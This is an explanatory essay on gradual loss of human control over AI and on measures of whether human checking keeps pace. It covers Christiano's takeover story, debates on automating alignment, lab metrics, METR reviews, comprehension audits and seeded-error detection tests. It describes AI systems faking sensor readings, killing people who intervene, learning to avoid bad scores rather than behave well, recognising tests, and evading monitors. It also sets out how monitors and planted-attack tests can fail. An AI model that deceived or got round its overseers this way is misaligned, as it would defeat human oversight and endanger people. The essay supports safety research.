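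People keep adding checks. They audit the auditors and install a hundred backups for each camera that somebody might tamper with. Most factories now make parts for other factories. AI systems build the sensors and maintain the rules that hold drone owners responsible for attacks. People know the rules work because nobody is dying. But they can't find out whether a factory makes widgets or weapons without asking another AI system, and training has shaped that system's answers so that trouble never comes up.

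For a while, AI watchdogs can explain why a small problem might become a serious one, and people act on the warnings. Later, people can't tell the real warnings from the false ones. Ordinary auditors report no problem. Auditors trained to be more sceptical always report a problem but can't demonstrate it in a way people understand, so people stop listening.

Finally, the detection system fails, and no report shows the failure. Machines destroy the sensors or take them over and make them show that all is well, and they stop or kill anyone who tries to intervene. The AI systems don't prevent this disaster because they had learned to prevent the ones that would show up on camera.

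In Christiano's deliberately extreme story, AI is harder to align than he expected, society handles it more competently, and the outcome is worse. He put the story at perhaps the 10th to 20th percentile on each count. Treating the three as independent gives a chance of between one in 1,000 and one in 125 that a world would be at least that extreme on all of them. This is only a rough guide, because harder alignment makes a bad outcome more likely.

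He also assumed that the AI systems keep trying to make things look good to people and don't develop other goals. The events take about three years, which felt a bit fast to him. He thought a far slower change would be much less frightening because people would have time to solve the problems. He doubted that a real society would cope even this well, and suggested that AI systems might openly commit fraud and theft until the mechanisms for correcting them broke down.

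### Testing the premises

The argument behind the story needs four premises:

1. Results become people's only guide to the quality of AI work.
2. Fixes improve only what people can already measure.
3. Stopping is too costly.
4. People's understanding grows more slowly than the automated world.

Programmers rely on results more than they used to, but they still have other ways to judge code. In open-source AI projects, reviewers write fewer comments per line of code than they did in early 2024, but people still review most changes. In mathematics, Lean can check a proof that nobody has read.

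Relying on results is also normal. In his talk *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, Christiano says that he doesn't know how an Amazon warehouse works, and trusts that somebody had reasons for running it that way. He worries about a world where no human knows. He argues that the less people understand a kind of work, the more they will train AI systems on the outcomes of the systems' decisions.

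There is good evidence that fixes mostly improve what people measure. When developers train a model against a check, they remove the faults that the check can detect. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had AI agents devise ways to train models out of ten bad habits, such as deception and flattery, and the best methods significantly reduced them. This is real progress, but the researchers chose habits that public benchmarks could already measure.

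People can also invent new measures. *Dynamical models of AI governability*, by the AI research group EleutherAI, describes the race between AI and its overseers mathematically. It predicts that newer audits will find more misbehaviour in the same older AI models, and EleutherAI found support for this in Anthropic's published reports on its models. Auditing has therefore improved, although the older audits must have missed some misbehaviour. People in Christiano's story can invent new measures too, but only by anticipating problems, which is slow. The premise is therefore too strong, but the story needs only that new problems appear faster than people can think of ways to measure them.

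In the story, a country that shuts down its automated economy becomes militarily irrelevant unless its rivals do the same. Nobody has yet faced a choice on that scale. Many developers in METR's follow-up avoided working without AI, which suggests that stopping would be unpopular, but they could still have done their tasks by hand. OpenAI has paused an internal deployment to build new safeguards, according to the newsletter post *OpenAI shares some alignment problems*. A company gives up much less in a short pause than a country would in the story's shutdown, so the pause is weak evidence of whether a country would stop.

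The evidence on how well people understand AI's work differs between fields. Programmers have fallen behind the code that AI agents write, but mathematicians soon simplified the AI proof about Landau-Siegel zeros. They made that effort because they had wanted the answer for decades, and few people would work as hard to understand one factory's supply chain.

The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah raised a more general objection in a comment on Christiano's 2019 essay: the argument seemed to assume that human reasoning would stay as powerful as it is now, even though people could use AI to improve it. In the later story, people have superb AI tutors and are better educated than ever, but the world changes faster than they can learn. Nobody has compared these two speeds for a whole economy, so it is unknown whether this would happen.

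### Why the failure is slow

Each correction in the story works, so people have good reason to feel more confident after it, even though their checks may cover a smaller share of what can go wrong. Suppose AI work at a company can go wrong in 100 ways, and the company's checks cover 60. Over the next year, the company adds checks for another 30, but it also gives AI new kinds of work, which can go wrong in 100 new ways. The checks now cover 90 of the 200 ways, so coverage has fallen from 60% to 45%, and the number of ways not covered has risen from 40 to 110.

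The managers see only the 30 improvements. They can't calculate the 45%, because they don't know how many kinds of fault they have missed. If the missed faults are slow or rare, the company's record will keep improving for years, as the records of funds with hidden tail risk did.

EleutherAI's model describes the same race with a formula:

share of misbehaviour covered = *m* / (*m* + *e*)

Here *m* is the stock of monitors, audits and corrections, and *e* is the stock of possible failures they don't cover. Automation adds to *e* because larger and more unfamiliar systems are harder to observe, even if no AI system is trying to hide anything. AI systems that evade their monitors increase *e* further.

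The model then tracks the share of AI development work that is "uncooperative", meaning it tends to make the next generation of AI harder to oversee or correct. With EleutherAI's central settings, this share starts at 5% and eventually settles at about 25%, with no sudden change along the way. It passes 10%, which EleutherAI treats as high risk, roughly 1.4 years after AI begins to contribute more to AI development than people do.

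A gradual failure can still be fast. EleutherAI also ran the model with many different settings. Among the runs in which the uncooperative share ended above 20%, the fastest quarter passed that level within about five months of AI overtaking people. The misbehaviour people could observe usually rose with the true amount, so they often had some warning, but every safe run looked almost the same as some dangerous run.

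These dates aren't forecasts. EleutherAI says that several important settings rest on weak evidence, and that making detection and repair three to six times as effective would keep the uncooperative share just under 10%. In the model, all misbehaviour is the kind that spreads to later systems, which isn't true today. People in the model also never change their policies, however much misbehaviour they see, so it can't show whether real people would react in time.

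### Whether AI could repair the problem

Carl Shulman, a researcher who studies risks from AI, argued in the comments on Christiano's 2019 essay that a partial loss of control would be unstable. People with fairly well-aligned AI would immediately use it to build better-aligned AI and to reverse harms such as social media feeds that manipulate users to get clicks. If people had already lost the power to do this, they would go on to lose almost all control.

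Christiano had conceded part of this earlier in the discussion. His median expectation was that people would solve the problem well enough to avoid catastrophe, and he agreed that the middle period might look brief to an onlooker. He focused on it because it was the last time people could still change the outcome.

Another commenter, SoerenMind, replied to Shulman that partly aligned systems might aim at the wrong thing when people asked them to solve alignment. The plan would most plausibly work if people could check the solutions, but then supervising AI would have been relatively easy all along. In the 2021 story, Christiano assumes that powerful AI assistants do a huge amount of alignment work, but he still thinks there is a reasonable chance that the problem is too hard.

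Shulman's objection therefore depends on how well people can evaluate the repairs. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), Joe Carlsmith is especially optimistic about research that people can check with experiments or formal methods. He hopes that AI could do much of this work and that the results would help people safely automate the more conceptual research, which is harder to judge.

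Jan Leike, who works on alignment at Anthropic, makes a similar case in *Alignment is not solved* (2026). He argues that people only have to build an AI researcher that they can trust and that is as good at alignment research as they are, rather than align a superintelligence themselves. They could read and understand its work because it would be at a human level and in their own field. By then, Claude was already writing almost all of his team's research code.

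Leike accepts that much of this would stop working once people no longer understood what the models were doing. Developers would then be improving a score on a test they couldn't look at and didn't fully trust. His team also spent much of 2025 on difficult tasks with no clear standard of success, and made little progress.

*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, is the most detailed reply to this plan. It argues that AIs doing safety research could produce a convincing but badly wrong safety assessment without trying to deceive anyone. Training on human approval leaves the mistakes that reviewers are least likely to catch. Some of these may be ones a person would rarely make, such as naming a test file `scheming_test.py`, which reveals the test's purpose to the model being tested.

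Their other main worry is how to combine the evidence. Suppose ten studies each have a 20% chance of wrongly clearing a dangerous model. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten are wrong is about one in ten million. But if all ten rely on the same assumption, which has a 5% chance of being false, and all would be wrong if it were false, the chance is at least 5%. An overall assessment that treated the errors as independent would then be far too confident, even if every study were accurate about its own results.

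Scientists often recover from shared mistakes. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through an invisible substance called the aether, but experiments and a better theory led physicists to give up the idea. Bowkis and colleagues argue that developers can't rely on this process for a very powerful model, because they may discover their mistake only after the deployed model has done catastrophic harm.

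A reader of Leike's essay raised a similar objection, adding that a research project involves many small judgments, from how to structure the code to which results to plot, and nobody could check them all. Leike replied that most of these judgments don't matter much, and that people will keep evaluating the important results for some time, which gives them a chance to correct shared errors.

Anthropic's experiment with AI safety researchers gives some support to both sides. The agents far outscored the human researchers, but their methods didn't transfer cleanly to production-scale models. People could discover this limit because they could safely try the methods on those models. Bowkis and colleagues are concerned with cases in which trying the methods wouldn't be safe.

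### Whether better test results mean safer models

People disagreed in 2026 about whether developers can tell how well aligned their models are. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) argued that more capable models were also better aligned on several measures, though not by enough to match the higher stakes. In the discussion that followed, its author said that tests and monitoring miss some misbehaviour but aren't useless, so the gap between observed and actual alignment is limited. A critic replied that developers keep training away the misbehaviour they can observe, so their models will come to look aligned whether or not they are.

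A model that recognises a test might behave well only because it is being tested. According to Leike's essay, Anthropic removed a set of training data that had made Claude Opus 4.5 much better at recognising tests. The final model recognised tests less often and also misbehaved less. At least for that model, the good results don't seem to have come mainly from recognising the tests.

The evidence comes from a time when people could still read what a model did and judge whether it was bad. The essay *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* says this makes ground truth easy to get today. People would have no such way to get it for systems smarter than their overseers. The critic's objection is therefore weaker for current models than for those in Christiano's story.

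### Whether accidents would force a correction

AI systems that commit fraud or wreck computers would alarm people, and some expect such accidents to force a change long before anyone loses control. Christiano agrees that small failures could be excellent evidence. He thinks that if the danger is real, researchers will probably also be able to demonstrate it clearly in a laboratory.

Christiano worries more about how people would respond. Suppose an AI system damages a server, and the developer trains it not to do that again. The system might learn to behave well, or to prevent anyone from giving it a bad score afterwards. Either would avoid the penalty, and he says it is unclear which one training would produce. Each correction could therefore make the remaining problems harder to see.

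In a 2019 talk, Christiano pointed out that if people are good at fixing small failures, they may never have a medium-sized one alarming enough to make them change course. He also doubted that an alarming event would be enough. He imagined a language model threatening to kill a user's family, and predicted that people would carry on building language models anyway.

OpenAI's pause shows that developers sometimes respond to problems before a disaster. *OpenAI shares some alignment problems* praises the company for pausing and for describing what happened in detail, but complains that people have "become numb" to misaligned models and respond only when the misbehaviour interferes with a planned use. If so, developers will make many repairs after accidents but seldom decide to stop.

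Investors have also repeated mistakes after public losses. Two years after the volatility funds collapsed, some of another adviser's funds failed in a similar way. In both cases, people could work out what had gone wrong. Likewise, when the booking site's disk fills up, a programmer can find the log file and make the program clear it. But late in Christiano's story, investigators take apart a suspicious factory and find huge numbers of robots and components whose purpose they can't work out, so they wouldn't know what to fix even after a visible accident.

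## Measuring whether human checking keeps pace

People may not discover that they can no longer check a factory until there is an accident and investigators can't work out what its machines are for. AI developers now publish figures that might give an earlier warning, but most of these measure how much work AI does or how fast it improves, not how well people can check its work. Researchers have proposed tests that measure human checking directly, but AI developers have hardly begun to use them.

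### What Anthropic and OpenAI publish

In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed three sets of figures for AI developers to publish, and gave the company's own. The figures cover how much AI research is done by AI, how well the company oversees its AI agents, and how it divides its computing power.

The first set uses a scale from the research group Epoch AI that resembles the levels used for self-driving cars. It runs from AL0, where AI plays no part in a task, to AL5, where AI does the whole task without human involvement. At AL4, AI "leads", meaning it completes most of the task from a broad request while a person supervises, corrects it and approves the result.

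Claude led about 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development by August 2026, up from less than 1% in February, according to the Chinese news report *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (IT之家, 2026). Claude led or collaborated on more than 90% of the work, but did none of it fully autonomously. Anthropic based these figures on about 15,000 tasks collected from July's work records, Slack messages and other documents. It sorted the tasks into categories, with 378 categories at the finest level of detail. Claude investigated how staff did each kind of task, and a separate Claude model rated Claude's level of involvement.

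The ratings therefore came largely from Claude. If Claude tends to exaggerate its own part in a task, the second model may exaggerate Claude's part too. People could check this by rating a random sample of the tasks.

Even an accurate 26% would measure activity rather than understanding because, as Bodkin and colleagues point out, a person can supervise and approve work at AL4 without understanding it. The figure would be a warning if AI came to lead work where a hidden defect could do great harm while fewer people could explain that work. An overall percentage can't show this because it leaves out which tasks AI leads. A company could also change the percentage without changing how anyone works, by dividing tasks differently or by counting small corrections as collaboration.

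The second set of figures covers monitoring. One system checks agents' actions before they happen, and in August it blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions. Another examines finished work and flags about 100,000 transcripts a week. Only the 50 or so ranked highest go to human reviewers, about one in 2,000 of those flagged. If the software ranked a serious problem 60th, the reviewers would probably not see it that week.

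If people read a shrinking share of the flagged transcripts, or if serious problems turn up among those they hadn't read, human checking may be falling behind. The rate of blocked actions is harder to interpret, because a low rate could mean either that agents rarely try anything dangerous or that the monitor rarely detects it when they do.

The third set, on computing power, covers one week in July and shows almost nothing about human checking. Anthropic cautions that safety research usually needs less computing power than training a leading model, so the share used for safety research doesn't show how much effort goes into it.

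OpenAI's figures are similar, with 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. Fortune (2026) reports that the company announced in September that it had, by its own metrics, built an "automated research intern", a goal it had set the previous autumn. In November, OpenAI published a longer list of measures, including the cost of agents compared with human labour, how researchers divide their time, what they think of AI, and how much code and how many experiments they produce.

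*AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, which means running a trained model. Watching a training run is a form of checking, so people are already delegating some of their oversight. Udinmwen also reports that top researchers' coding agents cost $23,000 a day. Someone who directs that much work is unlikely to read most of it, but the cost doesn't show what they read or how else they check it.

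None of these figures measures whether staff understand the work. Bodkin and colleagues had already found the same gap in both companies' earlier figures. At that point, neither company had said at what value it would limit its use of AI.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic

Outside evaluators can examine what a company's own figures don't cover. METR has done this several times at Anthropic, looking mainly at how fast AI research is moving. That pace affects how much time people have to learn to check each new model.

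Anthropic's February 2026 risk report argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and Anthropic's less capable models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. Its evidence included a survey of how staff used Opus 4.6. METR thought the survey showed little about the overall risk because too few people had answered it, the framing was poor, and the answer options were too coarse. METR's earlier research had also shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a negative answer, a mistake that matters more in a small survey.

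METR also objected that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating any of it. METR still agreed that the risk was very low, because of other evidence such as its own tests of the model. It would probably have disagreed if it had relied only on the evidence in the original report. Outsiders would have found the report hard to assess because, as METR noted, it relied substantially on evidence that Anthropic had not published.

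For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), its staff spent 11 weeks at the company, interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the details:

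- The main estimate was a 1.9-fold increase in pace (95% confidence interval: 1.5 to 2.8).
- Other ways of analysing the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9.
- The estimate fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers.
- METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration.

*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. If models improve twice as fast, people have half as long to learn how to check one level of ability before the next arrives. However, METR measured the models' progress, not what staff understood, and is uncertain how far benchmark scores reflect ability in messier work.

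Readers also can't check most of the reasoning. Anthropic had the right to redact anything that wasn't public, and it removed more than half of the evidence METR found most informative. The company said this information could speed up other AI developers. Midway through the project, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing between safety research and making models more capable.

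A committee of the British House of Commons asked about the redactions, and White (2026) replied for Anthropic on 4 December in *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*. She declined to share the redacted material and accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR’s work". METR had kept the right to disclose that there were redactions and to say whether its findings depended on them. It also acknowledges that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticises redactions, which gives any evaluator in its position a reason not to criticise them.

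Private access can still reveal when a published figure is misleading. In August, Anthropic reported publicly that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR read the private version of the report and calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97 (Brinsa, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, 2026). The public statement was consistent with that number, but "roughly two" would have told readers more. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

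METR's own staff also use AI to check their work. On METR's site, Kwa (2026) used standard economic models to estimate what Anthropic's eightfold growth in merged code implies about research output. The models suggest that coding agents alone have more than doubled what a researcher achieves, if the new code is as good and as concise as the old. Kwa adds that some colleagues disagree, and that Claude checked the mathematics but no second person did.

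### Finding out what the checks miss

A company can learn about its checking by studying the errors that got through. Bodkin and colleagues describe a proposal by Chan and colleagues (2026) for AI developers to record how serious each past defect was, how long it took to find, and how people and software had reviewed it. Warning signs would include serious defects becoming more common, or careful human review no longer making them rarer.

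The average time to discovery can mislead when a company's output is growing. Suppose a company finds half of all serious defects after one month and the other half after 12. If it produces the same amount of code every month, the average time to discovery is 6.5 months. Now suppose output doubles every six months. The defects found this month include the quick ones from last month's code and the slow ones from a year ago, when the company wrote much less. The average falls to about 3.4 months, although the company finds no defect sooner.

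The company can avoid this mistake by tracking each month's code separately. It could count the serious defects per 1,000 changes that it finds within six months, then compare January's code with July's. The result can still be falsely reassuring if managers label serious defects as minor or the team stops looking for defects. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that these figures also arrive late.

I know of no AI developer that regularly publishes how severe the defects it finds are and how long they took to discover. Anthropic's study of whether its AI reviewer would have caught the bugs behind past claude.ai incidents was a partial example of such reporting.

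Chan and colleagues also propose testing oversight before anything goes wrong. A company would direct an AI system to subvert the research process, for example by sabotaging an experiment, and see whether its usual oversight caught the attempt. The booking site's owner could do the same on a small scale by telling an AI agent to remove a permission check during a routine change.

Outsiders have already run tests like this at both companies. In March 2026, METR reported that one of its staff had spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and had found several new vulnerabilities. In October, it reported that one person from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had also found new vulnerabilities in a similar three-week exercise at OpenAI. OpenAI says it has patched those that affected its live systems, though METR had not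 verified this, according to Bot Mutiny.

Any planted attack that succeeds is a warning, particularly if the company thought it had already fixed that weakness. Catching every planted attack is weaker evidence, because a monitor that catches 20 out of 20 could still miss up to 14% of attacks of the same kind, at 95% confidence. A capable AI system might also think of attacks that the testers didn't, and a company could tune its monitor to catch the attacks used in the last test. Bodkin and colleagues note that the proposal mainly tests automated oversight, so a company could pass even if its staff understood very little.

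### Asking people to explain the work

Lin and colleagues (2026) propose a minimum level of human understanding, which they call the Cognitive Integrity Threshold. Below it, people might still approve AI work, but their approval would mean nothing. According to Bodkin and colleagues, an organisation would regularly test its staff's understanding without AI and take corrective action if the results fell below the threshold.

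A falling score would give warning before anyone found a defect. But the proposal doesn't specify how an AI developer should set the threshold or what has to stop when staff fall below it. A developer could set the threshold low, or reuse questions until everyone knew the answers. Bodkin and colleagues know of no published rules for leading AI developers that make continued work depend on passing such a test.

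They propose comprehension audits to fill this gap. An audit resembles the oral examination for a doctorate. It covers one contribution, such as an experiment or a change to how the company trains its models. AI agents may have made hundreds of code changes for it, but the people who directed the work and accepted the results have to answer for all of it. The process has six steps:

1. **Preparation.** Auditors with expert technical knowledge learn how the company's systems and research methods work.
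2. **Monitoring.** They follow the research as it happens, including training runs, code changes and planned releases.
3. **Selection.** They choose some contributions at random and others because the work is important or shows signs of little human review.
4. **The meeting.** They study the contribution before telling the team, then question the team at short notice for perhaps 90 minutes. The team may use AI to find and display files, but not to analyse them or answer questions.
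5. **The grade.** The team passes, passes on condition that it fixes certain gaps, or fails. One critical gap is enough for a failure. The team can appeal.
6. **The response.** After a failure, the company pauses every release that depends on the contribution until the team has fixed the problem. A group that keeps failing loses its authority to release anything and may have to withdraw earlier releases.

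At least one person on the team must thoroughly understand the design of a contribution, how its code behaves, and how the team made its decisions. The team needs only good familiarity with the findings and the analysis. Nobody has to explain why a neural network behaves as it does beyond what the field as a whole understands.

If the auditors chose the booking site's cancellation function, they might ask what happens when a customer clicks twice. A team member who had thought about it could explain the risk of a double refund and how the code prevents it. If nobody had thought about it, the auditors would have found a critical gap, even if the site had never paid a double refund.

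Random selection makes it possible to calculate how many audits a company needs. If a quarter of all contributions would fail, the chance that 17 random audits all miss them is 0.75¹⁷, or about 0.8%. The auditors therefore have a 99% chance of finding at least one failure. Rarer problems take more audits:

| Share of contributions that would fail | Audits for a 90% chance of finding one | Audits for a 99% chance of finding one |
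|---|---|---|
| 5% | 45 | 90 |
| 10% | 22 | 44 |
| 25% | 9 | 17 |

One failure doesn't show how common failures are. Even if only 5% of contributions would fail, 17 audits have a 58% chance of finding at least one. The company can learn more from the number of failures, since it should expect about four if the failure rate is 25% and about one if it is 5%. If none of the 17 audits finds a failure, up to 16% of contributions could still fail, at 95% confidence. These calculations assume that failures are independent, so a company shouldn't choose all 17 contributions from the same few teams.

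Several failures in a random sample would suggest a problem across the whole company, while a single failure on a critical system would be enough to justify action. The most obvious way to cheat is to have an AI system explain the work the night before. Auditors can make this harder by asking unexpected follow-up questions and looking for records that somebody understood the work when they approved it. Auditors can also wrongly fail someone who understands the work but is nervous or is speaking a second language.

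Bodkin and colleagues say that an individual's performance review should not suffer after a failure. A paused release could still cost the company a lot of money, so managers would have a reason to pressure the auditors. But the prospect of an audit might do some good by itself. Bodkin and colleagues cite a 1996 experiment in which people who felt accountable for their decisions checked more and showed less automation bias.

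No AI developer is known to run these audits. They may become easier to arrange, because Anthropic plans to give evaluators from several outside organisations about as much access as its internal risk assessors have. According to Bodkin and colleagues, OpenAI has also committed to embedding outside auditors.

### Testing detection without the checker

People who can explain how a system works may still miss a fault in it. Gan and Gan propose testing directly whether people can detect faults, with the usual automated checker switched off. The test is meant to estimate verification capacity, the ability of the available people to detect a specified kind of error in the time they have.

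The tester first chooses the kind of error, such as a missing permission check. Next, the tester collects work that experts have verified, plants a known fault in some of it and leaves the rest clean. Reviewers who haven't seen any of it before then say which pieces are faulty. The tester counts two things:

- the hit rate, the share of faulty pieces that reviewers flag
- the false-alarm rate, the share of clean pieces that they flag by mistake.

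A reviewer can raise the hit rate simply by flagging more work. To separate ability from caution, Gan and Gan use a standard measure from psychology called *d′* ("d prime"):

*d′* = *z*(hit rate) − *z*(false-alarm rate)

The function *z* converts a percentage into a position on the bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. For example, *z*(50%) is 0, because half of the curve lies below the middle, and *z*(5%) is −1.645. A team that finds 50% of the errors with 5% false alarms has a *d′* of 0 − (−1.645), or 1.645. To find 90% of the errors with the same rate of false alarms, it would need a *d′* of 1.282 + 1.645, or about 2.93.

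| Errors found | Clean work flagged by mistake | *d′* |
|---|---|---|
| 50.0% | 5% | 1.645 |
| 78.9% | 20% | 1.645 |
| 90.0% | 5% | 2.926 |

The first two teams are equally good at telling faulty work from clean work, but the second flags work more readily. A team that flagged work at random would have a *d′* of zero. The experts who caught 44% of the errors in ratings of teaching videos, with a false-alarm rate of 10%, had a *d′* of about 1.1.

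With 100 faulty and 100 clean pieces, the standard error of the first team's *d′* is about 0.25. The true *d′* could plausibly be from about 1.16 to 2.13, so the team would find between 31% and 69% of errors at a 5% false-alarm rate. The test is precise enough to show that this team falls short of a 90% target, but not to detect a small change. Adding 300 clean pieces would reduce the standard error to about 0.16, because most of the uncertainty comes from the false-alarm rate, which is estimated from only about five false alarms in the original 100 clean pieces.

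The company can also measure how much its automated checker contributes. In Gan and Gan's model, the *d′* squared values of independent sources of evidence add up. Suppose the first team finds 91.1% of the errors when it can use the checker, still with 5% false alarms. Its *d′* squared rises from 2.71 to 8.96, so the checker adds 6.25.

The tester then scores the checker alone on the same work. If the checker's own *d′* squared is well above 6.25, the team isn't getting the checker's full benefit. The checker and the reviewers may be finding the same errors, or the reviewers may be deferring to the checker even when they know better (automation bias). If the checker's score falls on new work, it may be failing without any visible sign, and the company can start rebuilding its reviewers' skills before anyone reports a fault.

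A team is in trouble if its *d′* without the checker is clearly below the target. But a good score can mislead if the planted faults are easier to spot than real ones. Someone who wants a good result can choose obvious faults, and reviewers may learn to recognise the tester's style. Reviewers will also be more alert than usual in a test where half of the work is faulty. The tester could instead hide planted faults in the normal flow of work, but if one piece in 100 had a planted fault, it would take 10,000 reviews to include 100 of them. Someone would also have to make sure every planted fault was removed before release.

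The test should resemble the situation where the company would need its reviewers. An automated checker may fail because the software has changed in ways it can't handle, and the reviewers would then have to check unfamiliar code. A good score on familiar code would not show that they could do this.

Programmers have long planted faults in software to see whether their tests catch them, and nuclear operators must regularly pass tests, some on simulated emergencies. I know of no AI developer that publishes how often its staff catch faults unaided. Gan and Gan describe their method as a proposal, not a validated standard.

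### Measuring how fast skill fades

A company can estimate how quickly its reviewers lose skill by repeating the test. Suppose *d′* squared is 0.25 for untrained people and 4.25 for the company's reviewers, so skill accounts for 4.00. The reviewers rely on AI for two years with almost no practice, and then score 3.49 on a new set of cases. The part due to skill has fallen to 3.24, or 81% of its original level. If the loss was steady, they kept 90% of their skill each year. If they raise false alarms on 5% of clean work, they now find 59% of errors without the checker, down from 66%.

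Most reviewers will get some practice or training between tests, so the company has to separate what they lost from what they gained:

next score = share of skill that survives × previous score + effect of practice and training

Both scores are the part of *d′* squared due to skill. A statistician can use repeated tests of many people, and records of how much each person practised, to estimate the share of this skill that survives and the effect of practice. The records must show what people did, because a job title such as "reviewer" doesn't reveal whether someone diagnoses faults or only approves what the checker passes.

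Chance can make skill seem to fade faster than it does, because people who score unusually well on one test tend to score lower on the next. This may have happened with the Polish doctors. Gan and Gan's solution is to split each test into two halves and score them separately. Good luck on one half doesn't carry over to the other, so a statistician can use the second half to correct for luck in the first.

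Small tests can't detect slow losses. In the example, *d′* falls by 0.19 in two years, which is less than the standard error of a test with 100 faulty and 100 clean pieces. To have an 80% chance of detecting the fall, the company would need about 2,500 judgments of faulty work and 2,500 of clean work in each test. Fifty reviewers could provide these by judging 100 pieces each, if their results were independent. A small company could wait longer between tests or share test material with other companies.

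Retest results would be a warning if they showed reviewers' skill fading faster than practice and training restored it, or on course to fall below the target before new training could take effect. A company could hide the loss by letting reviewers prepare for the retest, or by testing only those who still practise. There is no sign that AI developers use such retests to track their reviewers.

The table compares the indicators:

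| Indicator | What it measures | Warning sign | How it can mislead | Who uses it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of research that AI leads, and agents' output | Activity | AI leads more high-stakes work that fewer people can explain | Claude supplied most of Anthropic's ratings, and an average hides which tasks AI leads | Anthropic and OpenAI publish figures of this kind |
| Blocked and flagged actions | Activity of the monitors | People read a shrinking share of what the monitors flag | A low rate can mean good behaviour or a poor monitor | Anthropic |
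| Speed of AI progress | How fast models improve | Models change faster than people can learn to check them | Results vary with the analysis, and redactions hide the evidence | METR, at Anthropic |
| Defects by severity and time to discovery | Past failures of checking | Newer code has more serious defects at the same age | Rapid growth makes discovery look faster, and less searching finds fewer defects | No known regular publication by an AI developer |
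| Planted attacks | Whether oversight catches sabotage | An attack succeeds | Real attacks may be more inventive | METR, at Anthropic and OpenAI |
| Minimum comprehension | Understanding without AI | Scores fall below the minimum | A company can set the minimum too low | No known use by AI developers |
| Comprehension audits | Whether a team can explain its work | Several random audits fail, or one on a critical system | Teams can rehearse, and managers can press auditors | No known use by AI developers |
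| Unaided detection of seeded errors | Ability to find a specified kind of error | *d′* is clearly below the target | Planted faults may be too easy, and reviewers too alert | No published results from AI developers |
| Repeated detection tests | Loss of skill over time | Skill fades faster than training restores it | Small tests miss slow losses, and people can prepare | No known use by AI developers |
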